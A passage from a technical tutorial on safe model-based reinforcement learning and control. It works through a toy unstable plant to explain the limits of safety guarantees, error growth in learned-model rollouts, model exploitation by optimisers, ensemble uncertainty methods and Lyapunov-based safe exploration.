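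The one-step condition has to hold at all of the infinitely many states in the region. Checking this takes only a few lines of algebra for a network with two neurons, but it is a hard computation for a large one.

### Why data alone cannot give a guarantee

Brunke and colleagues note that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement.

1. A guarantee has to hold for every dynamics in the plausible-model set.
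2. Data show how the plant responded only to inputs that someone has tried, in the states where they tried them.
3. Without prior assumptions, any dynamics that agree with the data are plausible. Some of them break the limit as soon as the controller tries anything new.
4. Sooner or later, the controller has to apply an input in a state where nobody has applied it before.

It follows that no controller has a guarantee. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about the first experiment, since for any starting state one can imagine dynamics that quickly take the system out of the safe region.

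Repeating a recorded cycle of states and inputs exactly avoids the fourth premise only if the plant responds as it did during the recording. That is a prior assumption, and the first run through the cycle had no guarantee. An engineer could also challenge the first premise by giving each possible dynamics a weight and requiring safety on average, in which case the weights are the prior assumption.

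Ahmadi and colleagues start with a set of dynamics that the engineer considers possible and remove every member that contradicts a recorded run. A starting state is safe if it is safe under all the remaining dynamics, so the safe set grows as more dynamics are removed. In the small plant, when the coefficient is known only to lie between 1.15 and 1.25, the safe set is |x| < 4. A single noise-free transition from x = 1 then determines the coefficient exactly, and if it is 1.2, the safe set grows to |x| < 5. For noise-free linear systems with n state variables, one of their algorithms either learns the dynamics from at most n safe one-step experiments or proves that safe learning is impossible.

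Even one missing fact can make a safety guarantee impossible. Suppose a = 1.2, but the engineer does not know whether a positive input pushes the state up or down. From x = 4.5, the next state is either 5.4 + u or 5.4 − u. For any u, at least one of these is 5.4 or more, which is past the point of no return at 5. No first action is therefore safe under both signs, although an engineer who knew the sign could bring the state down to 4.4.

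From x = 1, a test with u = 0.1 moves the state to either 1.3 or 1.1. This reveals the sign, and the state is easy to bring back from either position. A small enough test is safe as long as x is below about 4.17, where 1.2x reaches 5. Waiting can make the test unsafe, since one step with no input takes the state from 4 to 4.8. If there is a disturbance of up to 0.1, the test input has to exceed 0.1 to stand out from it, and the point beyond which no controller can guarantee recovery moves from 5 to 4.5. The test is then safe only when x is below about 3.58.

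The fixed rule u = kx cannot replace the test. The closed loop has the coefficient 1.2 + k under one sign and 1.2 − k under the other. These average 1.2, so at least one is 1.2 or larger. Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier proved that memory does not help if the controller is linear. Testing first and then choosing the direction of the correction does work, and it is a nonlinear rule.

Much of the theory of exploration avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, so every mistake can be undone. The small plant is not ergodic, because no controller can return it from 5.1 to 0. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Moldovan and Abbeel call the assumption impractical for most physical systems, which would break before an algorithm had explored them properly.

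Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examined a learner that does without this assumption but must still eventually become optimal in every computable environment. Such a learner must keep trying everything. With probability 1, it either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, which they count as incapacitation. Their proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and does at least as well as the mentor in the long run, so its performance guarantee relies on the mentor's competence instead of a prior assumption.

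Another option is to accept some failures. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) considers repeated choices among several machines, some of them unsafe, and gives an algorithm that detects all the unsafe ones in a finite expected number of rounds. Accepting failures may be reasonable when a failure only breaks a cheap part, but not when it could injure someone.

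### The usual assumptions

Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the dynamics are continuous, that the model's error has a known bound, and that a safe policy is available at the start. These assumptions are common in this field.

The usual form of continuity is Lipschitz continuity, which means that, for some constant L, the values of a function at any two points x and y differ by at most L|x − y|. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that without continuity, a slight change to the policy could lead to drastically different behaviour. Some machines violate the continuity assumption, such as walking robots, whose joint speeds change almost instantly when a foot hits the ground.

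With a known L, a measurement in one state also limits how the system can behave in nearby states. Suppose the engineer knows that the input adds directly to the next state but not that the rest of the dynamics is linear. A single noise-free measurement shows that the state moves from 1 to 1.2 with no input. If L = 1.25, this measurement proves that u = −1 brings the state closer to the target from anywhere between 1 and 4.2. If the engineer can justify only L = 2, the proof covers states between 1 and 1.8. If the engineer wrongly assumes L = 1.1, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 9, when the true limit is 5. A second measurement, from 2 to 2.4, would reveal the error, because the result changes by 1.2 over a distance of 1, but no finite number of measurements can confirm that a value of L is correct everywhere.

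The second assumption is that the model is calibrated. In the version that Berkenkamp and colleagues use, the true next state differs from the prediction by at most a known multiple of the model's standard deviation. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all states, inputs and amounts of data at once. For Gaussian processes, the proof usually relies on an upper bound on the "RKHS norm" of the unknown part of the dynamics. This is a measure of complexity that tends to be larger for functions that vary more abruptly. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions determined by how the user specified similarity between points.)

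Safe Bayesian optimisation can tune a controller's settings through trials on the real machine, and researchers in the field have questioned this bound. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) finds that the norm is well understood in theory but that it is unclear how to derive a numerical bound in practice. According to *PACSBO* (2024), too high a bound can make an algorithm overly cautious, while too low a bound may lead to unsafe trials. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on this bound.

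*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* instead uses only a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that a Lipschitz constant is similarly difficult to estimate, and proves safety for an algorithm that overestimates the norm from data. Such an estimate still requires an assumption about how the function behaves between measurements, because a narrow spike there could raise the norm without affecting the data. A Lipschitz constant at least has a physical meaning, so an engineer may be able to derive one from masses, forces and speeds.

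The third assumption is that a safe starting policy is available. Berkenkamp and colleagues need one that stabilises the plant in some small region around the target. An engineer may be able to design it with a rough model, since most models are accurate locally. Vignola and colleagues need a policy that stays below the cost budget, with a margin, under every dynamics that the prior knowledge allows. In one of their experiments, with a race car, this knowledge came from recordings of earlier drives. No safe starting policy exists for the small plant when it starts at 4.5 and the sign of the input is unknown.

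Theorems with such premises assume part of their conclusion, since all the safety of the first experiment comes from the premises. But assuming a policy that is safe within 0.5 of the target is modest compared with proving that a learned policy is safe within 4 of it. The error bound is a more serious concern because it has to hold in places where nobody has taken measurements, and if the engineer has guessed the bound, the guarantee is only as reliable as that guess.

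### Linear systems that are hard to stabilise

Even under strong assumptions, a learner can need an impractical amount of data. Suppose the engineer knows that the plant is linear, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) plus noise, and can measure every state variable, but doesn't know A or B. The engineer must find a matrix K for which u = Kx makes the closed loop stable. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) proved in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

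The example is a chain of n variables. The input acts on the last variable, and each variable passes on a fraction μ of its value to the one before it. The first variable neither grows nor decays by itself, and noise disturbs it at every step. The system has two versions, which differ only in whether the second variable pushes the first up or down. One version needs a negative first entry in K and the other needs a positive one, so the learner has to discover the sign. One test step was enough to find the sign in the small plant, but in the chain the effect of the input has shrunk to μ^(n−1) of its original size when it reaches the second variable, and the noise in the first variable hides the little that remains.

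The theorem covers all linear systems whose couplings have at least strength μ, for some μ below 1. How hard the worst of them is depends on the controllability index κ, the smallest number of steps in which the inputs could steer a noise-free state anywhere. Let N be the number of samples, σ² the limit on the average squared input, and δ the permitted probability of failure. Any algorithm that succeeds for every system in the class, however it chooses its inputs, needs

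Nσ² ≥ ½ · (1/μ)^(2κ−2) · ((1−μ)/μ)² · log(1/(3δ)).

In the chain, κ equals n. For μ = 0.5, σ² = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives the following numbers.

| State variables | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 5 | 243 |
| 10 | about 249,000 |
| 20 | about 261 billion |

At 100 samples a second, collecting the last of these would take more than 80 years. Tsiamis and colleagues also show that the growth is at most exponential in κ, so plants whose inputs reach every variable quickly are much easier. In a simple model of a robot arm with a motor at every joint, the torques change the speeds in one step and the positions in the next, so κ is only 2.

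The noise in the chain enters only one variable. Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether the problem could remain hard with noise in all of them, which would excite every part of the plant and make it easier to identify. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, showed that it can. The first variable of their systems grows by a factor r > 1 per step, and the coupling v along the chain is below (r − 1)/2. Two such systems differ in a single number, the direct effect of the input on the first variable. This effect is zero in one system and m = 2(2v/(r−1))^n in the other. As n grows, the systems become almost identical, yet no single K stabilises both. The learner has to tell them apart, which takes at least

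N ≥ (σ_w²/(2σ_u²)) · ((r−1)/(2v))^(2n) · log(1/(3δ))

samples, where σ_w² is the variance of the noise and σ_u² limits the average squared input. With r = 1.2, as in the small plant, v = 0.05 and n = 10, the two systems differ by about 0.002. If σ_w² = σ_u² and δ = 0.05, the learner needs at least 995,000 samples, and each further state variable multiplies the number by four.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues also simulated a learner that knows everything except that one number. It estimates the number by least squares and then computes the optimal controller for the estimate. They repeated this 200 times for each dimension, and the amount of data needed for 90% of the controllers to stabilise the true system grew exponentially with the dimension.

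Both lower bounds apply to controllers of the form u = Kx. Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier later found that a linear controller with memory can stabilise both systems of the 2023 pair. No linear controller, with or without memory, can stabilise both systems in an unstable version of the pair with the unknown sign. The bounds also describe the worst systems in a class, which a little knowledge of the machine can rule out. For example, an engineer who can read the direction of the coupling from a drawing does not have to learn the sign.

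An experiment that needs few samples is not necessarily safe, either. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (2022), some earlier algorithms need only a number of samples proportional to the dimension, but an unstable plant's state can grow exponentially with the dimension while the algorithm collects them. In the small plant, the state grows from 1 to 5.16 in nine steps without input.

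## How wrong a learned model can be, and how its error is bounded

Even with plenty of data, a learned model is slightly wrong. In a rollout, each prediction starts from the previous prediction instead of a measurement, so earlier errors carry forward and each step adds a new one. Over a long rollout, the total error often depends more on the plant's dynamics than on the model's single-step accuracy.

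### How errors grow over a rollout

Let x(t) be the plant's state and y(t) the model's prediction of it, starting from the same point under the same policy. Write g for the true closed loop, which maps each state to the next, and ĝ for the model of it. After one more step, the error has two parts:

|y(t+1) − x(t+1)| ≤ |ĝ(y(t)) − g(y(t))| + |g(y(t)) − g(x(t))|

The first part is the model's one-step error, which we take to be at most ε. The second is the existing error after the true dynamics have acted on it. If these stretch distances by at most a factor L, the second part is at most L times the existing error. The total is therefore at most ε after one step, ε + Lε after two, and after T steps

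ε(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, this bound is about 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. A model ten times as accurate reaches the same bound just 24 or so steps later. The one-step error bound must also hold at the predicted states y(t), which may be ones that the plant never visits and nobody has measured.

The formula is very pessimistic for a closed loop that contracts, meaning that it brings nearby states closer together. If L is below 1, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the rollout. Under the two-neuron policy, the small plant's loop multiplies distances by 1.2 when the state is more than 1 from the target and by 0.2 when it is closer. Using the larger factor throughout, the formula allows an error of 455 after 50 steps. But a run from x = 3 comes within 1 of the target in four steps. Its error is at most 0.054 at that point,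 and that bound then falls towards 0.0125. If the engineer replaced the policy with a fixed list of inputs, the factor would be 1.2 at every step and the error really could reach 455, so a model that is good enough to predict a stabilised loop can be useless for predicting the same plant without feedback.

Random disturbances allow a different kind of bound, which compares the distribution of simulated runs with that of real ones. Suppose the disturbance is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the mean of the model's prediction is off by 0.01. The true and predicted distributions of the next state then overlap by 96%. Over T steps, the distributions of whole runs differ by at most 4% times T, so the bound grows linearly with T instead of exponentially. Without noise the argument fails, because two exact predictions that differ at all do not overlap. Vignola and colleagues assume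 Gaussian noise to use a bound of this type. Under a weaker assumption about the noise, the amount of data in their theorem would grow exponentially with the horizon.

### Model exploitation

The analysis so far assumed a fixed policy. An optimiser compares many policies or plans by their predicted return, which is too high when the model's errors favour the plan being evaluated.

Suppose a model of the small plant is exact except when x is between 4.5 and 4.6 and u is above 0.9. There it predicts a next state of 0, but the true next state is about 6.4. If test transitions are spread evenly over all inputs and all states within 5 of the target, only one in 2,000 falls in this region, so the average error is about 0.003. Now suppose a planner starts from x = 4.4 with the reward −x². Full correction brings the state back in about a dozen steps, with a return of about −127. But the model predicts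 a return of −39.6 for a plan that lets the state rise to 4.5 and then applies u = 1 to bring it to 0. The planner chooses this plan, and the plant goes to about 6.4, from which no controller can bring it back.

This is called model exploitation, and it can happen without such an obvious flaw. For example, a model might predict the returns of 1,000 equally good plans with independent errors drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The plan with the highest predicted return would then be overrated by about 3.2 on average, even though the errors average out to zero over all plans.

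Average test error is therefore a poor guide to the error under the optimised policy. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the likelihood of a model's one-step predictions does not always correlate with control performance. They tried giving some training data more weight than others. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, review later attempts to fix the mismatch. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training objectives that account for how much a prediction error matters for control.

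Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, express exploitation as a gap C between returns:

true return ≥ return in the model − C.

If every policy's return in the model is within C of its return on the plant, the policy that is best in the model is at most 2C worse on the plant than the best policy there. This condition is hard to establish for every policy, because a small gap for the policies that collected the data does not limit the gap for the policy the optimiser chooses.

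A stricter standard is that the model should never rank two policies in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this is essentially unattainable when the set of policies is large. The model will misrank some pair of policies unless the true and learned dynamics rank all policies in the same order, or one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem does not establish that the difference is large or that an optimiser will find the pair. If the model's predicted return for every policy is within C of the true return, only policies whose true returns differ by at most 2C can be ranked in the wrong order. The paper also defines a relaxed form of exploitation, with a tolerance, and derives a planning horizon within which it cannot occur.

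In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that predicted returns can be too high in the kind of model behind Dreamer, a widely used method for learning control from camera images. Such a model compresses the images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how the list will change. The researchers trained models on four simulated tasks, including a running cheetah and a hopping robot, with five million-step training runs per task. They collected 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per run. Rollouts from unfamiliar states tended to drift towards states that were common in the training data, even when the simulated body would have gone elsewhere. If these familiar states had high rewards, the model overestimated the return. A policy trained on such rollouts may learn behaviour that earns its reward only in the model.

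The gap between predicted and actual return varies a lot in practice. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measures this gap for every executed plan to test whether a gradient-based planner exploits a model more than planners that sample. All the planners overestimated their return, by 2.05 to 2.19 with 10-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 with 30-step plans. Much of this is expected because the estimate of rewards beyond the end of the plan is deliberately high. The paper found no evidence that combining gradients with sampling made exploitation worse than sampling alone. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual returns differed only slightly when a controller swung up a two-link pendulum, over three training seeds with ten test episodes each. This is probably because the controller predicts only a short way ahead and replans at every step,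 but the result comes from one fairly simple task.

### Short rollouts and uncertainty penalties

Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) bound C by adding up the worst mismatch between model and plant over the rollout, counting early errors again at every later step. If later rewards count in full, C grows roughly with the square of the horizon, so it is about 20 times as large for 50 steps as for 10. An algorithm can reduce C by shortening its rollouts or by using the model only where it is accurate.

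Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO, 2019) takes the first route, using short rollouts from visited states. Janner describes the rollout length as a compromise between two errors. The first arises because recorded data come from older policies, which made choices that the current policy might not make. Longer rollouts reduce this error, because the model can simulate the current policy, but they accumulate more model error. Janner found that models predicted single steps well enough under later policies to make some simulation worthwhile, at least on the simulated robots he tested. Because the rollouts start from many visited states, they can cover much of a long task even when each is short, but no single short rollout can show a consequence that appears only a hundred steps later.

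Another remedy subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward, so that the optimiser avoids states and inputs where the model may be wrong. Someone has to choose the penalty's weight, as with the crash penalties in the delivery robot's reward. The remedy also depends on the uncertainty estimate being high where the model is wrong, because errors with low estimated uncertainty receive almost no penalty.

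### Noise and epistemic uncertainty

Noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is part of the system, so collecting more data does not reduce it as it does epistemic uncertainty. For example, an engineer might estimate the coefficient of the small plant from repeated tests at x = 1, with a disturbance whose standard deviation is 0.05. After 100 tests, the standard error of the coefficient is 0.005, but the next state still has a standard deviation of 0.05. At x = 4, the uncertainty about the coefficient contributes 4 × 0.005 = 0.02 to the uncertainty of the prediction, while the noise is unchanged.

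PETS, short for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling, made this distinction central to neural-network models in 2018. Each network in its ensemble predicts an average next state and a variance. The variance represents noise, and disagreement between the averages represents epistemic uncertainty. To choose an input, PETS samples many input sequences, keeps those with the highest average return over simulated runs, and samples again near them. If only one network in five had the faulty patch from the previous example, the state would grow in four-fifths of the simulated runs, which would lower the plan's average return and make PETS less likely to choose it.

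In a common version of PETS, the algorithm picks a network at random for every step of a rollout. This treats uncertainty about a fixed coefficient as if the coefficient varied randomly from step to step. Suppose one network has learned a coefficient of 1.15 and another 1.25, and the rollout starts from x = 4.5 with full correction. If the plant's coefficient is 1.25, it is 1.25 at every step, and the state reaches 5.5 after five steps. Only one simulated rollout in 32 uses the second network for all five steps. If the algorithm keeps the same network for the whole rollout, one in two does.

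Curi (2022), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Practical Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that averaging over epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty fails in many situations, and that safety, robustness and efficient exploration require planning with epistemic uncertainty. An average over plausible model coefficients cannot support a guarantee, because a guarantee requires a set of models that contains the true dynamics.

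### The Gaussian-process bound

Gaussian processes come with a theorem that gives such a set. In the version that Vignola and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f_j(z) − μ_j(z)| ≤ β·σ_j(z), where β = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(d/δ))).

Here z is a pair of state and input, f_j(z) is the true value of the jth of the d state variables at the next step before noise, and μ_j(z) and σ_j(z) are the mean and standard deviation that the Gaussian process predicts for f_j(z) given the data. The inequality holds for all z, all state variables and all stages of learning at once, so the engineer can look at the results after each experiment without invalidating the probability.

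γ is the maximum information gain, which measures how much the same number of measurements could reduce the uncertainty if they were placed as informatively as possible. It is the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/σ_w²) over all placements of the measurements, where K is the matrix of similarities between the measured points and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise. B is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of the difference between the true dynamics and the prior guess.

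For the small plant, we can work this out by hand. We define the similarity of two states as their product, x·x′, so the Gaussian process considers only functions of the form a·x, and we use zero as the prior guess. The norm of a·x is then |a|. The three transitions in the first section gave an estimate of 1.194 for the coefficient. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the posterior standard deviation at x is 0.0109|x|. For states within 5 of the target and δ = 0.05, γ is 5.15. The table shows the results for different values of B. Its last column ignores future disturbances.

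| Assumed B | β | Range for the coefficient | Recovery guaranteed within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.28 | 1.136 to 1.251 | 3.98 |
| 2 | 6.28 | 1.125 to 1.262 | 3.81 |
| 10 | 14.28 | 1.038 to 1.350 | 2.86 |

An ordinary 95% interval would use 1.96 instead of β, but it is valid only if the data are checked once. Requiring more confidence widens the interval only slightly. With B = 2, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises β from 6.28 to 7.11. Choosing a larger B as a precaution widens it more, though this effect shrinks as σ does. With 100 times as many transitions from the same states, the coefficient is known to within about 0.016 even with B = 10.

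The first row of the table wrongly assumes a bound of B = 1, when the true coefficient is 1.2. The range happens to contain 1.2, but the theorem no longer gives any probability that it will. The engineer would notice the error in this example because the norm is a coefficient and its estimate is above 1.

B is harder to interpret with the similarity functions used for nonlinear dynamics. A common choice is the squared exponential, exp(−r²/2ℓ²), for two points at distance r, where the user sets the length ℓ. Suppose the prior guess is too low by 0.1 at one point and too high by 0.1 at another. If the points are ℓ apart, the norm of the difference is at least 0.23. If they are ℓ/10 apart, it is at least 2.0, even though the errors are the same size. Exact measurements can therefore show that B is too small but, as with a Lipschitz constant, they cannot show that it is large enough.

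Vignola and colleagues suggest using a simulator or earlier data as the prior guess, with B covering the mismatch between that guess and the real machine. A good simulator makes B smaller, but someone still has to justify its value.

The theorem bounds the model's error over a single step. Over a plan of several steps, β·σ replaces ε in the first formula of this section, and the errors compound as before. Algorithms that stay safe while learning have to allow for this growth.

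### What disagreement in an ensemble measures

Neural ensembles, as Curi notes, have no comparable guarantee of calibration. The networks start from different weights and are often trained on differently weighted copies of the data. Their disagreement measures how much the prediction varies with these differences in training. It does not bound the prediction's error, since all the networks can make the same mistake.

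Suppose five networks learn the small plant from data with |x| below 2.5, and an unmodelled spring begins to act at 3. For x = 4 and u = −1, they predict next states of 3.78, 3.79, 3.80, 3.81 and 3.82, with a standard deviation of 0.016. If the spring makes the true next state 3.5, the average prediction is wrong by 19 standard deviations. A sixth network trained in the same way would probably make a similar prediction.

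Recalibration corrects an ensemble whose predicted uncertainty is too small or too large on data it was not trained on. Curi uses temperature scaling, which multiplies the ensemble's standard deviation by a factor α for each state variable. The procedure chooses the α that makes predicted probabilities best match observed frequencies on a validation set. For example, if the ensemble's 80% intervals contain only 60% of the outcomes and the errors are roughly Gaussian, α should be about 1.5.

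That makes the intervals better calibrated on average, for single steps and for data like the validation set, but they can still be wrong at particular states. In the spring example, multiplying 0.016 by 1.5 still leaves the true state more than 12 standard deviations away. An optimised policy may also take the plant to states that are rare in the validation set. Conformal prediction can attach a formal probability to the intervals, but in its basic form that probability is also an average over data like those used for calibration.

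Papers that prove safety for Gaussian processes sometimes switch to ensembles for larger experiments. Vignola and colleagues do this and report good results in simulation and on hardware, but their theorem does not cover the ensemble version.

### Deciding where to trust the model

Disagreement is a useful signal even without a proof. MBPO uses the same rollout length everywhere at a given stage of training, although the model may be accurate for dozens of steps from one state and for none from another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) introduces MACURA, an algorithm that stops a rollout when disagreement exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, MACURA starts many rollouts from recorded states, measures the disagreement after the first step of each, takes a chosen quantile of these values, and averages that quantile over the rounds of training so far.

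*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) also changes how the model generates each step. Its method, Infoprop, combines the networks' predictions into one estimate of the plant's average behaviour and noise, and treats the networks' disagreement as interference added to it. Suppose the estimated noise and the disagreement each have a variance of 0.01. Sampling from a randomly chosen network gives a next state with a variance of 0.02, twice that of the estimated noise. Infoprop takes such a sample, moves it halfway back to the combined average, and adds fresh noise with a variance of 0.005, which gives a total variance of 0.01, the same as the plant's estimated noise.

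Infoprop also estimates how much information about the real next state is lost at each step because the networks disagree. A rollout ends if the loss in one step exceeds the 99th percentile of the losses on recorded transitions. It also ends if the total loss over the rollout exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile of those recorded losses, so small errors cannot build up indefinitely.

The researchers compared the three methods on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using a model trained with 120,000 interactions. MBPO's rollouts were 11 steps long and spread widely, and MACURA's were at most 10 steps long. Infoprop's ran for up to 100 steps and stayed close to the distribution of real data. In a full learning algorithm tested on several simulated robots, Infoprop performed at least as well as MACURA and clearly better than MBPO. But longer and more accurate rollouts did not always help.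 Learning was unstable on the humanoid, the most difficult case they tested, probably because the networks that estimate returns overfitted. On the four-legged ant, the rollouts became shorter during training as the model overfitted to early data.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) applies a similar idea to learning from a fixed data set. It removes the cap on rollout length and stops a rollout only when its uncertainty passes a threshold, which can be as high as the largest uncertainty in the data set.

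In their 2026 position paper, Frauenknecht and colleagues report that Infoprop also worked on hardware, the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that falls over without fast control. The robot collected data, a computing cluster retrained the ensemble and improved the policy in simulation, and the robot tried the new policy. After 11 minutes of real driving, the policy raced substantially better than a nonlinear model predictive controller. This is strong evidence that a learned model can be useful for long rollouts on a robot that is hard to control, but the experiment covers only one robot and one task, and a good lap time does not bound the model's error.

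The derivation of Infoprop assumes that, wherever the algorithm uses the model, the ensemble has no significant bias and does not underestimate the noise. The algorithm selects those regions based on the ensemble's own uncertainty. In the spring example, the five networks agree in a region where they are all wrong, so the algorithm could still use the model there.

For models that work with camera images, disagreement between networks can fail as a sign of error even when the networks disagree at first. Berger and colleagues trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. This measure detected uncertainty about individual steps, but it fell as rollouts drifted back to familiar states, even though the predicted body position was still wrong. On a similar running task, an ensemble that worked directly with positions and speeds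 became more uncertain as its error grew. The comparison of how the rollouts drift is partly visual, and the researchers call those results observations rather than definitive findings.

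## Guarantees that hold while the controller is still learning

A model becomes accurate only where there are data, so to improve it, the controller has to take the plant into states where the model's predictions are still uncertain. On a real machine, each of these experiments has to be safe given the data from earlier ones.

Most methods that guarantee safety during learning rely on a fallback controller, a simple controller known to be safe in some region. They allow an experiment only if the fallback could still take over afterwards under every plausible model. The methods differ in how they check this condition and how they define safety.

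### Growing a region of attraction

In the 2017 algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues, safety means never leaving the region of attraction. The plant has no random disturbance, but measurements of it are noisy. The engineer supplies a rough model and an initial policy that stabilises the plant close to the target, and a Gaussian process learns the rough model's error. The algorithm also needs a Lyapunov function v, which has to fall at every step. Since the next state is uncertain, so is the next value of v, and the algorithm starts by computing an interval for it:

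v(μ(x, u)) ± L_v·β·σ(x, u)

Here μ and σ are the predicted next state and its standard deviation, β is the multiplier from the Gaussian-process bound, and L_v is a Lipschitz constant of v. After each new measurement, the algorithm keeps only the overlap between the new interval and the earlier ones, so the bounds never get looser.

For the small plant we can take v(x) = |x|, which has L_v = 1. With the three transitions from the first section and B = 2, the coefficient is at most 1.262. From x = 3 with full correction, the next state is at most 2.79, so v falls by at least 0.21.

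The algorithm cannot check the decrease at every state, so it checks only the points of a grid and demands a larger decrease there. Suppose every state is within τ of a grid point, adding up the distances along all the axes. The condition at each grid point x is

upper bound on the next v < v(x) − L·τ, where L = L_v·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_v

and L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. To see where L comes from, move a distance τ away from the grid point. The current value of v changes by at most L_v·τ. The input changes by at most L_π·τ, so state and input together change by at most (L_π + 1)τ, the next state by L_f times that, and the next value of v by L_v times that again. If the condition holds at all grid points with v ≤ c, then with probability at least 1 − δ the whole set v ≤ c belongs to the region of attraction.

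Suppose the engineer of the small plant uses L_f = 1.3. The two-neuron policy has L_π = 1, so L = 3.6. A grid of 100 cells between −5 and 5 has τ = 0.05, so the margin L·τ is 0.18. The check passes at x = 3, where the guaranteed decrease is 0.21, but fails at x = 3.2, where it is only 0.16. The check also fails within about 0.24 of the target, because v is too small there to fall by the margin. In that region, the algorithm relies on the initial policy.

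The algorithm then improves the policy. Finding the policy with the largest certified region would be ideal but is intractable in general, so the practical version uses gradient descent to lower the predicted long-term cost of a neural network policy, with a penalty for violating the decrease condition. It then computes the certified region of the resulting network. If the region has shrunk, the algorithm can return to the previous policy, so a poor optimisation does not compromise safety.

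The algorithm then chooses an experiment from the pairs of state and input for which the state is in the certified region and the upper bound on the next v is at most c. After any such experiment the plant is still in the region, and the current policy can bring it back. The algorithm picks the pair with the widest interval. In the small plant, with c = 3.1, this pair is at the edge of the region, where the input has to be below about −0.81. At x = 2, any input up to 0.57 is safe, including ones that push the state outwards.

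Ten measurements at x = 3.1 would narrow the range for the coefficient considerably. The table shows how far from the target the check then succeeds, assuming the new estimate is 1.2.

| Data | Highest plausible coefficient | 100 cells | 1,000 cells | No grid margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three transitions | 1.262 | 3.13 | 3.75 | 3.81 |
| Ten more at x = 3.1 | 1.230 | 3.57 | 4.27 | 4.35 |
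| Coefficient known exactly | 1.200 | 4.10 | 4.91 | 5.00 |

More data enlarge the region, but with the coarse grid even perfect knowledge of the plant certifies only 4.1 of the true 5.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the experiments takes the plant out of the region of attraction. They also prove that, after a finite number of measurements, the algorithm has explored at least as much as an idealised algorithm that starts from the same safe set and is given the next value of v to within a chosen ε. The second result assumes that the algorithm can bring the plant to any state in the certified region. Wendl and colleagues object that the method relies on manually resetting the system at each time step.

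### The pendulum and the cost of the grid

The 2017 experiment used a simulated inverted pendulum with a motor too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The rough model was linear, ignored friction and underestimated the mass, so the policy that was optimal for it pushed too weakly and stabilised only a small region. Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced that policy with a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons each. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the region the policy could actually stabilise. Control had improved greatly, and the pendulum had never fallen.

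The researchers considered the theorem's β too conservative and used a fixed value of 2 in the experiment. They acknowledge that the decrease condition then holds with high probability for each state separately, rather than for all states jointly. In the first row of the table, β = 2 would extend the check on the coarse grid from 3.13 to 3.80, but there would then be no bound on the probability that the check is wrong somewhere in the region.

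A grid with 100 cells per axis has 10⁴ cells for the pendulum's two state variables, angle and angular speed, but 10¹² for a system with six. At a million checks per second, one pass over the larger grid takes more than eleven days. The margin also grows with the number of variables, because τ sums the distances along all axes. With the same cell width and the same L, it is three times as large for six variables as for two. The check does not have to run in real time, since any certified policy is safe to use while the algorithm works on the next one. For larger systems, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest a grid with an adaptive cell size.

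### Value functions as Lyapunov functions

In the pendulum experiment, v is the policy's long-term cost J(x), which the algorithm computes anyway when it improves the policy. If future costs count in full, this is a natural choice. The long-term cost from x is the cost r of the current step plus the long-term cost from the next state x′, so

J(x) = r + J(x′) ≥ J(x′).

J therefore falls whenever r is positive. (The published paper has a misprint here. Its inequality sign points the other way, which would mean that the value rises along a run.)

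The experiment discounts future costs, however, and then J(x) = r + γJ(x′). Solving for J(x′) shows that the value falls only if

r > (1 − γ)·J(x).

Positive costs are not enough to ensure this. The small plant with no control, a cost of x² and γ = 0.5 is a counterexample. Its state grows by 20% per step, so the undiscounted cost is infinite, but the discounted cost is a finite 3.57x². The condition would require x² to exceed 1.79x², which is false for every x. Because the loop is unstable, J rises by 44% at each step.

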